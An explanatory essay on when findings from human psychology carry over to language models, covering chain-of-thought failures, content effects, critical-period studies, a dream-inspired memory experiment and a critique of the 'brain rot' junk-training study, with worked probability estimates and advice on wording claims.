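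Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has an 80% chance of showing a particular human effect if it shares the process behind it, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If someone who is 50% confident that people and the model share the process predicts the effect and then sees it, their confidence should rise to 80%. If someone instead looks at the model's behaviour first, then searches ten unrelated human effects for one that resembles it, a match is weaker evidence. If each effect has a 20% chance of matching by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one will match even when the model shares none of the processes. Finding a match should then raise their confidence from 50% to 53% at most.

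The model's behaviour could be identical in the two cases. The predicted match is better evidence because it could easily have failed to appear.

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters in itself that a prediction came before the data. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that it matters mainly because a successful prediction is evidence against overfitting, which is building a hypothesis around accidents in the data. On this view, a resemblance noticed afterwards can still be strong evidence if there was only one candidate effect and one sensible way to describe it. With language models there are usually many candidates. For example, a falling test score could resemble distraction, tiredness, boredom, forgetting or ageing.

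*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a paper on how models read "some" and "or", removes much of this freedom. If someone says that some of the guests have left, people usually take it to mean that not all of them have. They do so less often when they also have to hold something in memory. The paper predicts the same for models that answer without thinking first. It counts the prediction as false if a memory load changes the rate by less than 3 percentage points, both with and without thinking, so nobody can call a one-point difference in the human direction a match.

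Selection can also distort a whole literature. If researchers try twenty human effects on a model and write up only the four that appear, readers see four successes and no failures. Researchers can correct this by reporting every effect they tried and comparing the success rate with the rate for tasks chosen in some other way.

### Tasks on which thinking makes people worse

Chain of thought usually helps models, especially in mathematics. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where it hurts performance among those that people do worse when they think in words. They picked six kinds of task from the psychological literature and adapted a representative study of each for models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The counts below cover all 50 comparisons between answering directly and using a chain of thought.

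| Task | Why thinking in words may hurt people | Models with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings from an artificial grammar | Statistical patterns are hard to put into words | Worse in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Recognising a face | Descriptions list features and miss their arrangement | Worse in 6 of 6 |
| Learning categories with exceptions | Explaining favours broad rules | Worse in 3 of 3 |
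| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Explaining how both statements could be true hides the conflict | Worse in 5 of 15; some large gains |
| Judging when tilted glasses will spill | Imagining the movement works better | Worse in 3 of 5, none significantly |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | There is too much to hold in memory | Worse in 5 of 12, three of them because one model often gave no answer |

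In the grammar task, hidden rules generate strings of letters. The model sees 15 strings and judges whether a new one follows the same rules. Across 4,400 problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% when it answered directly to 64.4% with chain of thought, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's more prominent figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares GPT-4o answering directly with o1-preview, a different model that always reasons first. The human finding is less secure than the table suggests, since only some studies find that people do worse when they look for the rules verbally.

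The task with exceptions produced the most specific match. Models had to learn which of ten vehicles belonged to class A and which to class B, with feedback after each guess. One feature, such as the climate a vehicle suited, predicted the class 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique number plate, so a model could get every answer right by memorizing the plates. Answering directly, GPT-4o had a perfect round after about three passes through the list. With chain of thought it needed 12.5 on average and often never got there, because its accuracy levelled off at about 80%, the score it would get by relying on the one predictive feature. A general loss of ability would not explain a plateau at that level, but reliance on a broad rule would, and people who explain their guesses also tend to settle on broad rules.

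A follow-up test fits the human finding less well. Liu and colleagues replaced the number plates with a code of 0 or 1 that predicted the class perfectly. Explaining helps people discover simple rules, so chain of thought should have helped GPT-4o find this one, but the model failed to complete a perfect round within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials. GPT-4o may favour features that sound meaningful, such as climate, over simple rules. In the original task, telling GPT-4o to ignore the other features and check for matching plates eliminated the gap, so chain of thought had changed the model's approach without removing its ability to do the task.

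### Verbal overshadowing and its replication

The face task is based on an effect called verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task. Later studies found smaller effects, and psychologists began to doubt the original result.

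In 2014 Alogna and colleagues published replications from about thirty laboratories, which had all fixed their methods in advance. People who described the robber straight after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him, and those who waited 20 minutes before describing him were 16 points less likely. The effect is therefore real but depends on timing, whereas the link between media multitasking and distractibility shrank in larger samples and no comparable condition restored it. Because every line-up contained the robber, the replications couldn't show whether describing a face damages recognition or only makes people more reluctant to choose.

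For the model version, Liu and colleagues generated 500 problems in which the target and all five candidates matched the same description of features such as hair, eyes and age. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two of the six models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so their small drops mean little.

The first picture stayed in the model's input while it chose, so the effect can't come from words interfering with a fading memory. The explanation on Liu and colleagues' conference poster could apply, because it concerns what descriptions leave out. People recognise faces largely by how the features are arranged, but tend to describe the features one by one. But the most distinctive part of the human effect is its timing, and the model test had nothing corresponding to a 20-minute delay, so the results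 match only in the direction of the effect.

### The tasks that did not carry over

Liu and colleagues attribute the other three results to differences between people and models. The people in the logic study had no training in logic, while the models were trained on a great deal of text about it. With chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of logic problems rose from 51.4% to 94.3%. In the apartment study, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each, while the models had 320 statements in their input the whole time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% on the easiest sets. In the glasses task, people do better when they imagine tilting the glass, but models have no experience of movement. The glasses result is weak evidence of no effect, because with only 100 problems, a drop smaller than roughly 13 points would not be significant.

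The apartment result may have another explanation. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested in a large replication whether people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought, and found no such advantage. If careful thought doesn't make people worse at this task, there was no human effect for the models to reproduce.

Before presenting the results, the paper gives its reasons for expecting these three tasks to differ, but it later offers much the same reasons as suggested explanations. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the sorting the team had decided in advance.

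The team checked whether human findings had helped them locate failures by comparing their 50 results with 378 from an earlier survey of standard benchmarks. Out of 100,000 random samples of 50 from that survey, none had a larger average drop in performance, and only 11 had at least as many drops. The comparison includes all six tasks, even those where the human finding didn't carry over to models. But the calculation treats the 50 results as independent, although they come from six tasks and mostly the same few models. The survey also includes a lot of mathematics, where chain of thought tends to help. A better comparison would use psychological tasks on which thinking helps people or makes no difference. If chain of thought made models worse on those tasks just as often, the human findings would have helped only by supplying unusual tasks.

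*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the study as an example of psychology guiding the search for failures in models. Later work on other tasks confirms that chain of thought can lower performance. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports this effect when models have to infer a pattern from examples in their context, which is close to the grammar task. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) describes three artificial-language experiments on GPT-4o and a reasoning model, o3-mini. Both models resembled people in learning syntax, but o3-mini resembled people more than GPT-4o did in learning word forms, so reasoning doesn't always make a model less human-like at learning patterns.

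With newer models, whether thinking helps or hurts depends heavily on the model and the question. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which covers tasks about the letters in a string, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse after one worked example and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always thinks, scored above 99% on two tasks after four examples. The paper attributes the harm to irrelevant variation in format added by written reasoning, which has little to do with why people struggle. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions about physics. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) bases new hypotheses about tests of implicit bias on the grammar result, and reports important limits to that account.

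### Believable conclusions

People judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Many accept "all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly", although the conclusion doesn't follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. In one experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) point out that content effects have been more consistent across tasks than many other cognitive biases.

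The team tested whether language models, which learn from text full of human knowledge and beliefs, would show the same effects. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers, and gave the same problems to people. The five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, are now several generations old.

The simplest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Neither the people nor any of the models were significantly less accurate when the right answer was unbelievable. On the harder task of judging whether an argument was valid, believability affected the judgments of the people and all five models. The arguments that people found difficult also tended to be difficult for the models, even after controlling for believability, though the association was modest, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26.

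The last task was a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choices are D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is familiar, for example that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The models also did better with realistic rules, significantly in three cases and marginally in the other two.

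However, people and models made different mistakes on Wason's puzzle. People often picked the two cards named in the rule. Models did this less, and more often picked an irrelevant card such as F. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) highlight this difference in the summary of their published version, and add that people did much worse than the large models. The evidence on errors isn't entirely firm, because some of the models' mistakes were closer to the human ones when their answers were scored another way. But Shah and colleagues warn that a good overall fit can hide a failure on the comparison an experiment was designed to make.

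The prediction succeeded, and human text is a plausible common cause. Lampinen and colleagues describe two ways this could work. Models might copy faulty arguments that people have written, or they might learn to favour believable conclusions because most human writing is believable and favouring them helps predict text. People could have developed the same habit because it usually leads them to the truth. The team suggests changing the training data to see which features matter. One such experiment would remove faulty arguments from the text but leave the facts alone. If models are only copying those arguments, the effect should shrink or disappear.

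In a later study of models' internal representations, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi found that models represent validity and plausibility in closely aligned ways, which leads them to confuse the two. To explain the effect in people, the researchers favour dual-process theory, in which a fast, intuitive system competes with a slower, deliberate one. If both accounts are right, the same effect has different mechanisms in people and models. Lampinen and colleagues, however, found that a single network showed both biased and consistent reasoning. They take this as a sign that human control over reasoning might also be more closely tied to intuition than dual-process theory assumes. Both groups accept that people and models show the same effect, so that alone can't settle their disagreement.

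### Learning a language late

*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) lists three critical-period effects in humans. People who start learning a second language late usually end up less proficient than people who start early. People who first encounter any language late don't fully master it. And people who stop hearing their first language early in childhood usually lose more of it than people who stop hearing it later. A large worldwide study has confirmed the first effect for grammar, although researchers still debate when the ability to learn a language starts to decline and what form the decline takes.

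Researchers disagree about what causes critical-period effects in language learning. The brain may become less adaptable as it matures, or learning a first language may make a second one harder to learn. If learning a first language is enough to cause the effects, a language model trained on one language and then another should show them too, even though it has no maturing brain.

In 2024 Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues tested whether a later start makes a second language harder for language models to learn, as it does for people. They trained models on pairs of languages, varied when the second one began, and found no such effect. Critical-period effects did appear when they added a penalty partway through training that made the weights harder to change, as a stand-in for a maturing brain.

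Studies of people have found that late learners struggle with some grammatical rules more than others. The main measure in *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model* (Muller, Lin and colleagues, 2025) could have hidden such differences, so the researchers looked at the specific rules used in the human studies. The model's learning varied from rule to rule, but for the most part they still found no human-like effect.

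Children adopted from abroad often forget their first language completely, yet keep traces of its sounds. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated this by training speech-recognition models on one language and then switching abruptly to another. The models kept traces of the first language, mainly in their earliest layers, and relearned it 14% faster than models never trained on it. The advantage disappeared when the team replaced the earliest layers with those of a model never trained on the first language. The experiment is good evidence that experience alone can leave a lasting trace, but it doesn't show that experience makes a second language harder to learn. Both phenomena are called "critical period" effects, and a prediction about one can succeed while a prediction about the other fails.

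Adding a human limitation can also change how a model learns. In *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, Mita, Yoshida and Oseki restricted a model's working memory early in training and gradually relaxed the restriction, roughly as working memory grows in childhood. The model did better on tests of syntax than conventionally trained models. This supports one theory of why young children learn language so efficiently, though the improvement could have other causes, and a higher syntax score is not itself a critical-period effect.

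Muller and colleagues conclude that experience alone doesn't produce the second-language effect in people. That inference also assumes that experience acts on a model much as it acts on a person. The safer conclusion is that a learner can be exposed to one language and then another without developing the difficulty that people have.

### Dreams and overfitting

In 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed that dreams stop the brain from overfitting. A day's experience is a small, repetitive sample, and a brain that learned it too exactly might cope badly with anything new. Engineers reduce overfitting in neural networks by adding noise during training, and Hoel suggested that dreams do something similar by replaying the day in distorted form. The theory implies that distorted replay should do little harm to memory and improve performance in new situations. Hoel drew on indirect evidence,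 such as studies of sleep deprivation, so this case starts from a theory rather than an established human finding.

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested the theory on Claude Opus 5.5 over ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night the model rewrote a text memory from that day's transcript, and the next day it had only that memory to rely on. A size limit based on human recall forced it to leave out most of the day. In some conditions, Zou corrupted 5, 10, 20 or 40% of the messages before the rewrite, either by inserting plausible wrong details or by mixing in passages from *Moby-Dick*.

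Afterwards the model answered factual questions and tried new tasks that depended on something it should have learned about the user. For example, a conversation about repotting a plant showed that one user only ever had about 15 minutes at a time. A model that had learned this would break a different job into short parts.

Zou expected corruption to help, but it did not. Recall fell from 76% to 60% when 40% of messages contained wrong details. *Moby-Dick* had no consistent effect on recall. On new tasks unlike the original conversations, the model acted on 19 of 36 facts about the user (53%) after a normal rewrite and on 13 to 16 (36 to 44%) after a corrupted one. All eight corrupted conditions did worse than the normal rewrite, but they share that one noisy baseline, so this is weak evidence that corruption did harm. The test was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

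Claude identified the random text and left it out of its memory. In one run with 40% *Moby-Dick*, the memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted but nothing from the novel. Claude recorded the plausible but wrong details as facts, often even when another message gave the correct ones. Hoel's theory concerns a learner that knows little beyond its own daily experience, whereas Claude had been trained on enough text to distinguish a whaling story from a chat about house plants.

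A more basic mismatch is that overfitting occurs when training adjusts a network too closely to its examples, but Claude's weights never changed during the experiment. Claude learned only by writing notes and reading them back, which is an in-context effect. In every condition, it also had instructions to fill the memory with specifics such as names, numbers and places during the nightly rewrite, which may have worked against general lessons. The result is therefore evidence against corrupting an agent's notes as a way to improve them, but very little evidence against Hoel's theory. Zou suggests two fairer tests, one that trains a small model on its daily experiences and another set in an invented world where corrupted text would be harder to spot.

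Zou also compares the stored errors to the misinformation effect, in which a wrong detail given after an event changes what people remember. The likeness is real, but Zou offers it as an interpretation of results that already have a simpler explanation, which is that the model read notes containing errors. People who study a list of related words also often remember a related word that wasn't on it, but Claude never made this error. A reader who heard only about the misinformation result would think the model's memory was much more like human memory than it was.

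### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Standing of the human claim | Prediction for models | Outcome | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammars, faces and exceptions | Mixed for grammars; upheld for faces | Chain of thought does harm | Mostly confirmed in 2024 models; varies in later work on other tasks | Putting things into words favours some patterns over others |
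| Logic, glasses and apartments | Doubtful for apartments | Chain of thought does harm | No consistent harm | Models lack the human limitation |
| Content effects | Consistent over decades | Believable content sways judgement | Confirmed, with different errors on Wason's puzzle | Human text as a common cause |
| Critical periods | Well supported; cause disputed | A late second language is harder | Mostly not found | No counterpart to a maturing brain |
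| Overfitted brain | A theory with indirect support | Distorted replay helps with new tasks | Not found | Weights never changed, and the model recognised noise |

In most of these cases, the analogy succeeded when the model shared the constraint behind the human effect and failed when it didn't. Models and people may both lose patterns that are hard to put into words when they have to reason in words. But models don't have to choose an apartment from a few fading memories, and their weights don't become harder to change at puberty. When Constantinescu and colleagues made a model's weights harder to change, the missing effect appeared. This is better evidence than the effect's absence alone because they changed one thing and saw the result.

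Researchers have to state a mechanism to name the constraint behind a human finding. If they know only that thinking hurts people on six tasks, they would predict the same result for models on all six. Knowing why it hurts gives them a reason to predict different results for the task involving faces and the one involving apartments. But content effects carried over to models even though researchers hadn't agreed on the mechanism, because models learn from text in which people display those effects.

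A successful prediction is stronger evidence when the match is more specific. GPT-4o's accuracy levelling off at 80% supports a particular mechanism far better than a simple drop would. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a less specific match. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought about sentences that people find hard to process, which looks human. But it also commonly wrote around 1,000 tokens, and sometimes 3,000, about simple control sentences that should need hardly any thought. This makes the match in direction weak evidence that the model processes sentences as people do.

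### How far four cases can support a rule

These cases are well documented, but they are not a random sample. The explanation of what separates the successes from the failures came after the outcomes were known, so it is itself an accommodation. A yes-or-no feature with no bearing on the outcome would still sort four cases perfectly about one time in 16. With 20 such features to choose from, the chance that at least one would do so is about 72%.

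A rival rule is that human effects that show up within a single sitting might carry over to language models, while those that depend on learning over days or years might not. This rule fits all four cases except the tasks that failed in Liu's study. Only the critical-period studies changed what models trained on, so the cases are also weak evidence about training effects such as "brain rot".

These four cases support the idea that shared constraints matter, and the idea also follows from the requirement that the process operate in both systems. To test it properly, researchers could collect human findings that nobody has tried on models. Psychologists who haven't seen any model results would rate how well each finding has replicated and whether models share the relevant limitation. The researchers would publish those ratings, then run every experiment on models, including the ones they expect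 to fail.

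## Weighing the evidence and wording the claim

A short calculation can combine the steps so far and show when doubts about a human finding should change expectations of a model. The numbers are invented for illustration.

### When the human dispute matters

Let h be the probability that the human effect is real, and let s be the probability that people and the model share the process behind it, if it is real. Suppose the training effect has a 0.9 chance of appearing if the human effect is real and the process is shared, and a 0.6 chance otherwise. Then:

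P(training effect) = 0.9 × hs + 0.6 × (1 − hs) = 0.6 + 0.3 × hs

The 0.6 is high because further training can easily lower a model's scores for reasons that have nothing to do with people. Llama's scores fell even after further training on clean web pages.

| | h = 0.4 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 0.612 | 0.627 |
| s = 0.8 | 0.696 | 0.816 |

Going from a doubtful human finding to a nearly certain one moves the prediction by one and a half percentage points if a shared process is unlikely, and by 12 points if it is likely. The prediction depends on the product of the two probabilities, so when either is low, changing the other has little effect. AI researchers would learn very little about language models from another hundred studies of media multitasking unless somebody first made a case that models share the process.

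The calculation also runs backwards. After someone observes the training effect, the probability that the human effect is real becomes:

h × (0.6 + 0.3s) / (0.6 + 0.3hs)

If h starts at 0.4, this raises it to 0.41 when s is 0.1 and to 0.48 when s is 0.8. Even certainty that the process is shared would raise it only to 0.50, because the training effect is at most 1.5 times as probable with the human process as without it. A fall in a model's scores therefore adds very little support to a disputed finding about people.

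### How the assumptions could fail

The results depend most on the 0.6, the chance that the prediction comes true without a shared process. "Scores will fall" is vague and could come true for many reasons. "The junk-trained model will lose more accuracy than the control for each irrelevant item" is more specific, so its chance of coming true without a shared process might be only 0.1. With that value and s = 0.8, raising h from 0.4 to 0.9 raises the probability of the prediction from 0.36 to 0.68. Observing the effect would then raise h from 0.4 to 0.83, or to 0.55 if s is 0.1.

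A specific enough result in a model could, in principle, tell us something about people, but a value like 0.8 for s is hard to justify. Evidence that two systems share a process has to include evidence about how the process works in people, and this is usually missing when the human finding is in dispute. Schulz and Scheuber are stricter. They say that even after a perfect match, the claim about people "still rests on human evidence".

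The calculation also gives the model the same 0.6 chance whether the human effect is unreal or is real but not shared, which could be wrong. Suppose we expect an effect because we think any learner loses skills it stops practising. If good trials found that people who read only short posts lost no skills, this would count against the general rule, and the model's chance should fall below 0.6.

Finally, using a single h means treating the human effect as either real or not, when the multitasking literature contains several claims. The link in questionnaires is very probable, but the analogy needs lasting damage to the ability to ignore distractions, which is much less probable. Using the probability of the questionnaire link as h gives far too confident an answer.

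### The verdict on "brain rot"

Here are the six questions from the start, applied to media multitasking and the junk-trained models.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What corresponds to what? | Very little: the people used several media at once, and the models read one stream of posts |
| Is the human effect real? | There is a link in questionnaires, but no secure link to distractibility in laboratory tests and no good evidence of a cause |
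| Do the tests correspond? | Retrieval tasks with distractors do, roughly; science questions and personality scores don't |
| What else could explain the scores? | Several things, none of them ruled out |
| Is the process shared? | Nobody has identified a candidate |
| Is there a distinctive prediction? | Extra losses from distractors, which the existing scores don't clearly show |

The multitasking finding adds almost nothing to the prediction. With h at 0.4 and s at 0.1, it raises the chance of a training effect from 0.6 to 0.612, and s is probably lower than 0.1 because the training contained no multitasking. The finding is even less useful for interpreting the drop, because that would mean attributing the drop to a process that nobody has found in the models or established in people.

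This verdict doesn't undermine the experiment. The human studies affect how the results sound, but Xing and colleagues didn't need them to establish the results. If every mention of people were deleted, the paper would still show that scores fell after junk, that Llama's losses were larger with larger shares of M1 junk, and that recovery was incomplete. It would no longer support its title, the phrase "cognitive decline" or the comment that Llama's personality changes match those of people.

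### Short texts, brevity and lost instructions

Three ordinary explanations compete with the human one.

The first is that the junk posts were short, with fewer than 30 tokens each, while the RULER tests have about 4,000. When the team varied length alone, Llama's RULER score dropped almost as much as it did with the full M1 definition. Length also accounts for much of the change in safety. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the risk score rose by 28.6 points when only length differed, by 6.4 when only popularity differed, and by 20.8 with M1.

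Other research confirms that the length of training texts can change a model's abilities, but the direction varies. *LongReD* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch, in which models trained further on long texts got worse at tasks with short ones, and attributes this to forgetting and distribution drift. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) found that fine-tuning on long texts generally improved performance on short ones. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), researchers trained models to reconstruct documents. The shortest documents helped a Llama model slightly but didn't lift a Qwen model above its baseline, while the longest led to overall improvements. *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) found that models instruction-tuned on short texts could cope well with longer ones, which counts against any simple rule that training on short texts ruins performance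 on long ones. These experiments are a good reason to control for length, but none of them used tweets, and they don't justify assuming that length explains everything.

The second explanation is learned brevity, and the errors on the science questions support it. Llama got 402 of the 1,172 questions wrong after training on posts chosen only for being short, and 501 wrong after training on the full M1 junk. Multiplying these totals by the share of each type of error gives about 120 wrong answers without any reasoning in the first case and about 375 in the second. Factual errors fell from about 134 to 59, but probably not because the model trained on the full junk knew more. A wrong answer counts as a factual error only if it includes some reasoning, and that model had mostly stopped writing any.

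These figures also show that shortness explains only part of the effect. Selecting tweets for popularity as well as length made the model leave out its reasoning far more often than selecting for length alone. Popular tweets may state opinions without giving reasons, though nobody has checked whether this caused the difference.

A third possibility is that the model forgot how to follow instructions. This clearly matters on RULER, because a round of instruction tuning closed most of the gap between junk and control. On the harder science questions, answered directly, the gap grew from 5.2 points to 7.1, a change small enough to be noise. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign of an inherent loss rather than a failure to follow instructions. That interpretation is reasonable for the science questions but weaker for RULER, where more instruction tuning narrowed the gap further.

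The RULER gap between junk and control was already 19.4 points after one pass through the data, compared with 18.7 after three. On the easier science questions, the gap grew only from 4.7 to 5.4 points, although Xing and colleagues write that additional passes amplified the damage. This looks more like a model quickly picking up a new style than gradually losing ability. But one pass contained more than 40,000 posts, so ability may still have declined gradually within it.

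General damage also remains possible. Schulz and Scheuber would rule it out by showing that unrelated abilities stayed intact, but Llama got worse at nearly everything it had room to get worse at. Their standard does help rule out the idea that the change appears only in text resembling the training data, since exam questions look nothing like tweets.

### The case for keeping the analogy

The human idea did lead researchers to test a text's popularity, which they might otherwise have missed. People who filter training data usually look at the writing, the facts and the educational value of a text. Xing and colleagues point out that earlier work had overlooked popularity because it has no obvious connection with a model's abilities. They tested it because popular trivia is central to the idea of brain rot in people, and it mattered more than length on the science questions.

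That is a real success, even if every study of media multitasking turns out to be wrong. A hypothesis only needs to be testable and worth the effort of testing, and further training on about a million tokens takes little compute.

The analogy has also caused problems. It led the team to define junk by both popularity and length, since both help a post hold people's attention, but combining them made the main result harder to explain. It also encouraged comparisons with a Turkish personality survey that were unlikely to show much. Nobody ran the experiment that the multitasking finding most directly suggests, in which the training text keeps switching between sources. The analogy would now be most useful for designing that experiment.

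### A better experiment

The first part of the experiment would cross length, popularity and quality, giving eight kinds of training text. M1 compares short, popular posts with long, unpopular ones and leaves out the two mixed combinations. Without those, researchers can't tell whether popularity does the same damage in long posts as in short ones.

If length and popularity are unrelated, only about 370 posts in a million are both long and popular (1.3% of 2.8%). Those posts contain roughly 40,000 tokens, so the researchers would need to start with about 30 million posts to match the size of the original training sets. They would need even more to divide the long, popular posts by quality. Human raters should judge quality, at least on a large sample.

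They could also change length by joining short posts on one topic into a long document or cutting long posts into pieces. The model would then train on the same words in documents of different lengths. This would test the effect of length more cleanly than comparing different posts.

The second part would be the analogue of multitasking. One set of models would train on several documents cut into pieces and interleaved. A second set would train on the same documents left whole. A third would train on the whole documents with meaningless breaks inserted where the first set's were cut, to separate the effect of switching between documents from the effect of interruption.

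The new element has to be the return to an unfinished document, because placing unrelated documents one after another is already normal. *Instella* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes joining randomly chosen short documents until they fill a long training sequence.

Interleaving is an especially good test because the human analogy and reasoning about training lead to opposite predictions. By analogy with heavy multitaskers, the models should become more distractible. But to predict the next word after a switch, they have to use the earlier part of the right document and ignore everything in between. Training would reward them for this, so they might well become less distractible.

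The researchers would need to train several models in each condition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the accuracy lost to distractors has a standard deviation of 2 points across identical training runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two conditions, they would need about nine runs of each. The eight-way design needs fewer runs overall, because with three runs of each kind of text they could compare 12 short-text runs with 12 long-text runs, and do the same for popularity and quality. They would first have to measure the real variation in a pilot. They should then repeat everything on models from other developers.

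Before training any models, researchers should preregister their predictions by publishing a dated plan of what they will measure and what would count as a failure. The most important prediction is how much more accuracy the experimental models will lose than the control models when distractors are added, on tasks of equal length where neither group scores near 100%.

| Explanation | Which texts do harm | Adding distractors at equal length | What should close the gap |
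|---|---|---|---|
| Short training texts | Short ones, popular or not | No extra loss | Joining the same posts into long documents |
| Learned brevity | Those that encourage short answers | No extra loss if the task needs no written reasoning | Supplying the reasoning |
| Lost instruction following | Any that resemble instructions least | No extra loss | Reading the answer from the model's probabilities |
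| Distractibility, by analogy with multitasking | Interleaved ones | Extra loss with many kinds of distractor | Removing the distractors |

If interleaving produced the extra loss and no other explanation could account for it, the multitasking analogy would have passed a test it could easily have failed. That still wouldn't show whether multitasking has this effect on people. If interleaving made no difference or reduced the loss, researchers would have good reason to drop the analogy, even if junk tweets still lowered scores.

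### Does psychological vocabulary help?

Fortune (2025) reported that "AI brain rot brought out an LLM's darkest traits". The traits were scores on a multiple-choice test, and the very large rise in psychopathy scores occurred in one of the four models. Xing and colleagues defend the test because it asks for decisions in concrete situations, whereas a model can make up answers to questions about itself. This makes the test better than a self-report questionnaire, but choosing an option in an imaginary situation does not show that a model has a personality disorder.

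*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews a wider dispute about such words. Some critics want researchers to call the text a model writes before its answer "intermediate computations" instead of "thoughts" or "reasoning", since it may not reflect how the model reached the answer. Others object to calling false statements "hallucinations", because the model hasn't perceived anything. McDermott made an older version of the complaint when he warned about "wishful mnemonics", in which a programmer names a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then feels that the program understands.

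These critics are right that a name can make a conclusion feel established before anyone has tested it. "Lesion" and "healing" do this in the "brain rot" paper, since both imply an injury. But replacing such words is difficult. The proposed substitutes for "hallucination" include "mirage", "bullshit" and "confabulation", which is also a term from human psychology.

On the other side, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we often predict a system best by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. We can predict a chess program's next move more easily by assuming it wants to protect its queen than by working through its code, and we can do this without taking a view on what the program really is. Mechanical language can also mislead, because someone satisfied with calling a model a text predictor has little reason to look for structure inside it. Researchers trained a small model only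 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's moves changed.

Freire and colleagues accept psychological terms as shorthand if researchers state the terms' scope and distinguish a comparison of functions from a claim about underlying capacities. They also recommend making the researchers the subject of the sentence, as in "we observed that the model's outputs scored as high as people's".

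Using the same words for models and people can easily make a result about one sound like a result about the other, which is an additional risk when the human finding is in dispute. Capraro describes how the vocabulary of language models, such as "prompting" and "training data", can spread to descriptions of human thought, much as people once described the mind in terms of hydraulics and later computers. A reader who learns that models suffer "cognitive decline" from junk posts may become more convinced that people do, although the calculation above gives almost no support for this.

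A useful test for a psychological term is whether it implies a prediction. "Distractible" implies that the model should lose more accuracy than a control when irrelevant material appears, so it is worth keeping as a hypothesis. "Cognitive decline" implies almost no prediction because it fits any drop in any score, and it also suggests ageing or disease. "Lower scores" could replace it with no loss of information.

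### Wordings and the evidence they need

| Wording | What it claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Inspired by research on people" | Where the idea came from | An accurate citation that mentions any dispute |
| "Training on these posts lowered these scores" | A training effect, with no analogy | Matched controls and repeated training runs |
| "Resembles the human finding" | Similar outcomes | A human finding that has held up, tests that correspond, and a report of every mismatch |
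| "As the human finding predicted" | The analogy gave a reason to expect the result | All of the above, plus a dated prediction that rival explanations don't share |
| "The model is distractible" | A similar function, perhaps with a different cause | Extra losses from many kinds of distractor, with rival explanations ruled out |
| "The same process as in people" | A shared cause | A well-supported account of the human process, and interventions with matching effects in people and the model |

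The rows are roughly in order of strength, but the claim that a model is distractible is about the model alone, so researchers could establish it without the multitasking literature. The dispute over people affects only the wordings that mention people, and the first of those requires little more than describing the dispute honestly.

The "brain rot" experiment supports the first wording and, for Twitter posts and the models tested, most of the second. More training runs would show how precisely the effect can be stated. The experiment doesn't support "resembles", because the human finding isn't well established and the models' exposure doesn't match the humans'. Headlines that say AI gets brain rot "like humans do" have even less support.

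A defensible summary might read: "Inspired by the popular idea of brain rot, researchers trained four language models on short, popular tweets. The models scored lower on several tests than copies trained on long tweets with no likes or replies. The experiment did not test whether scrolling or media multitasking harms people's attention."
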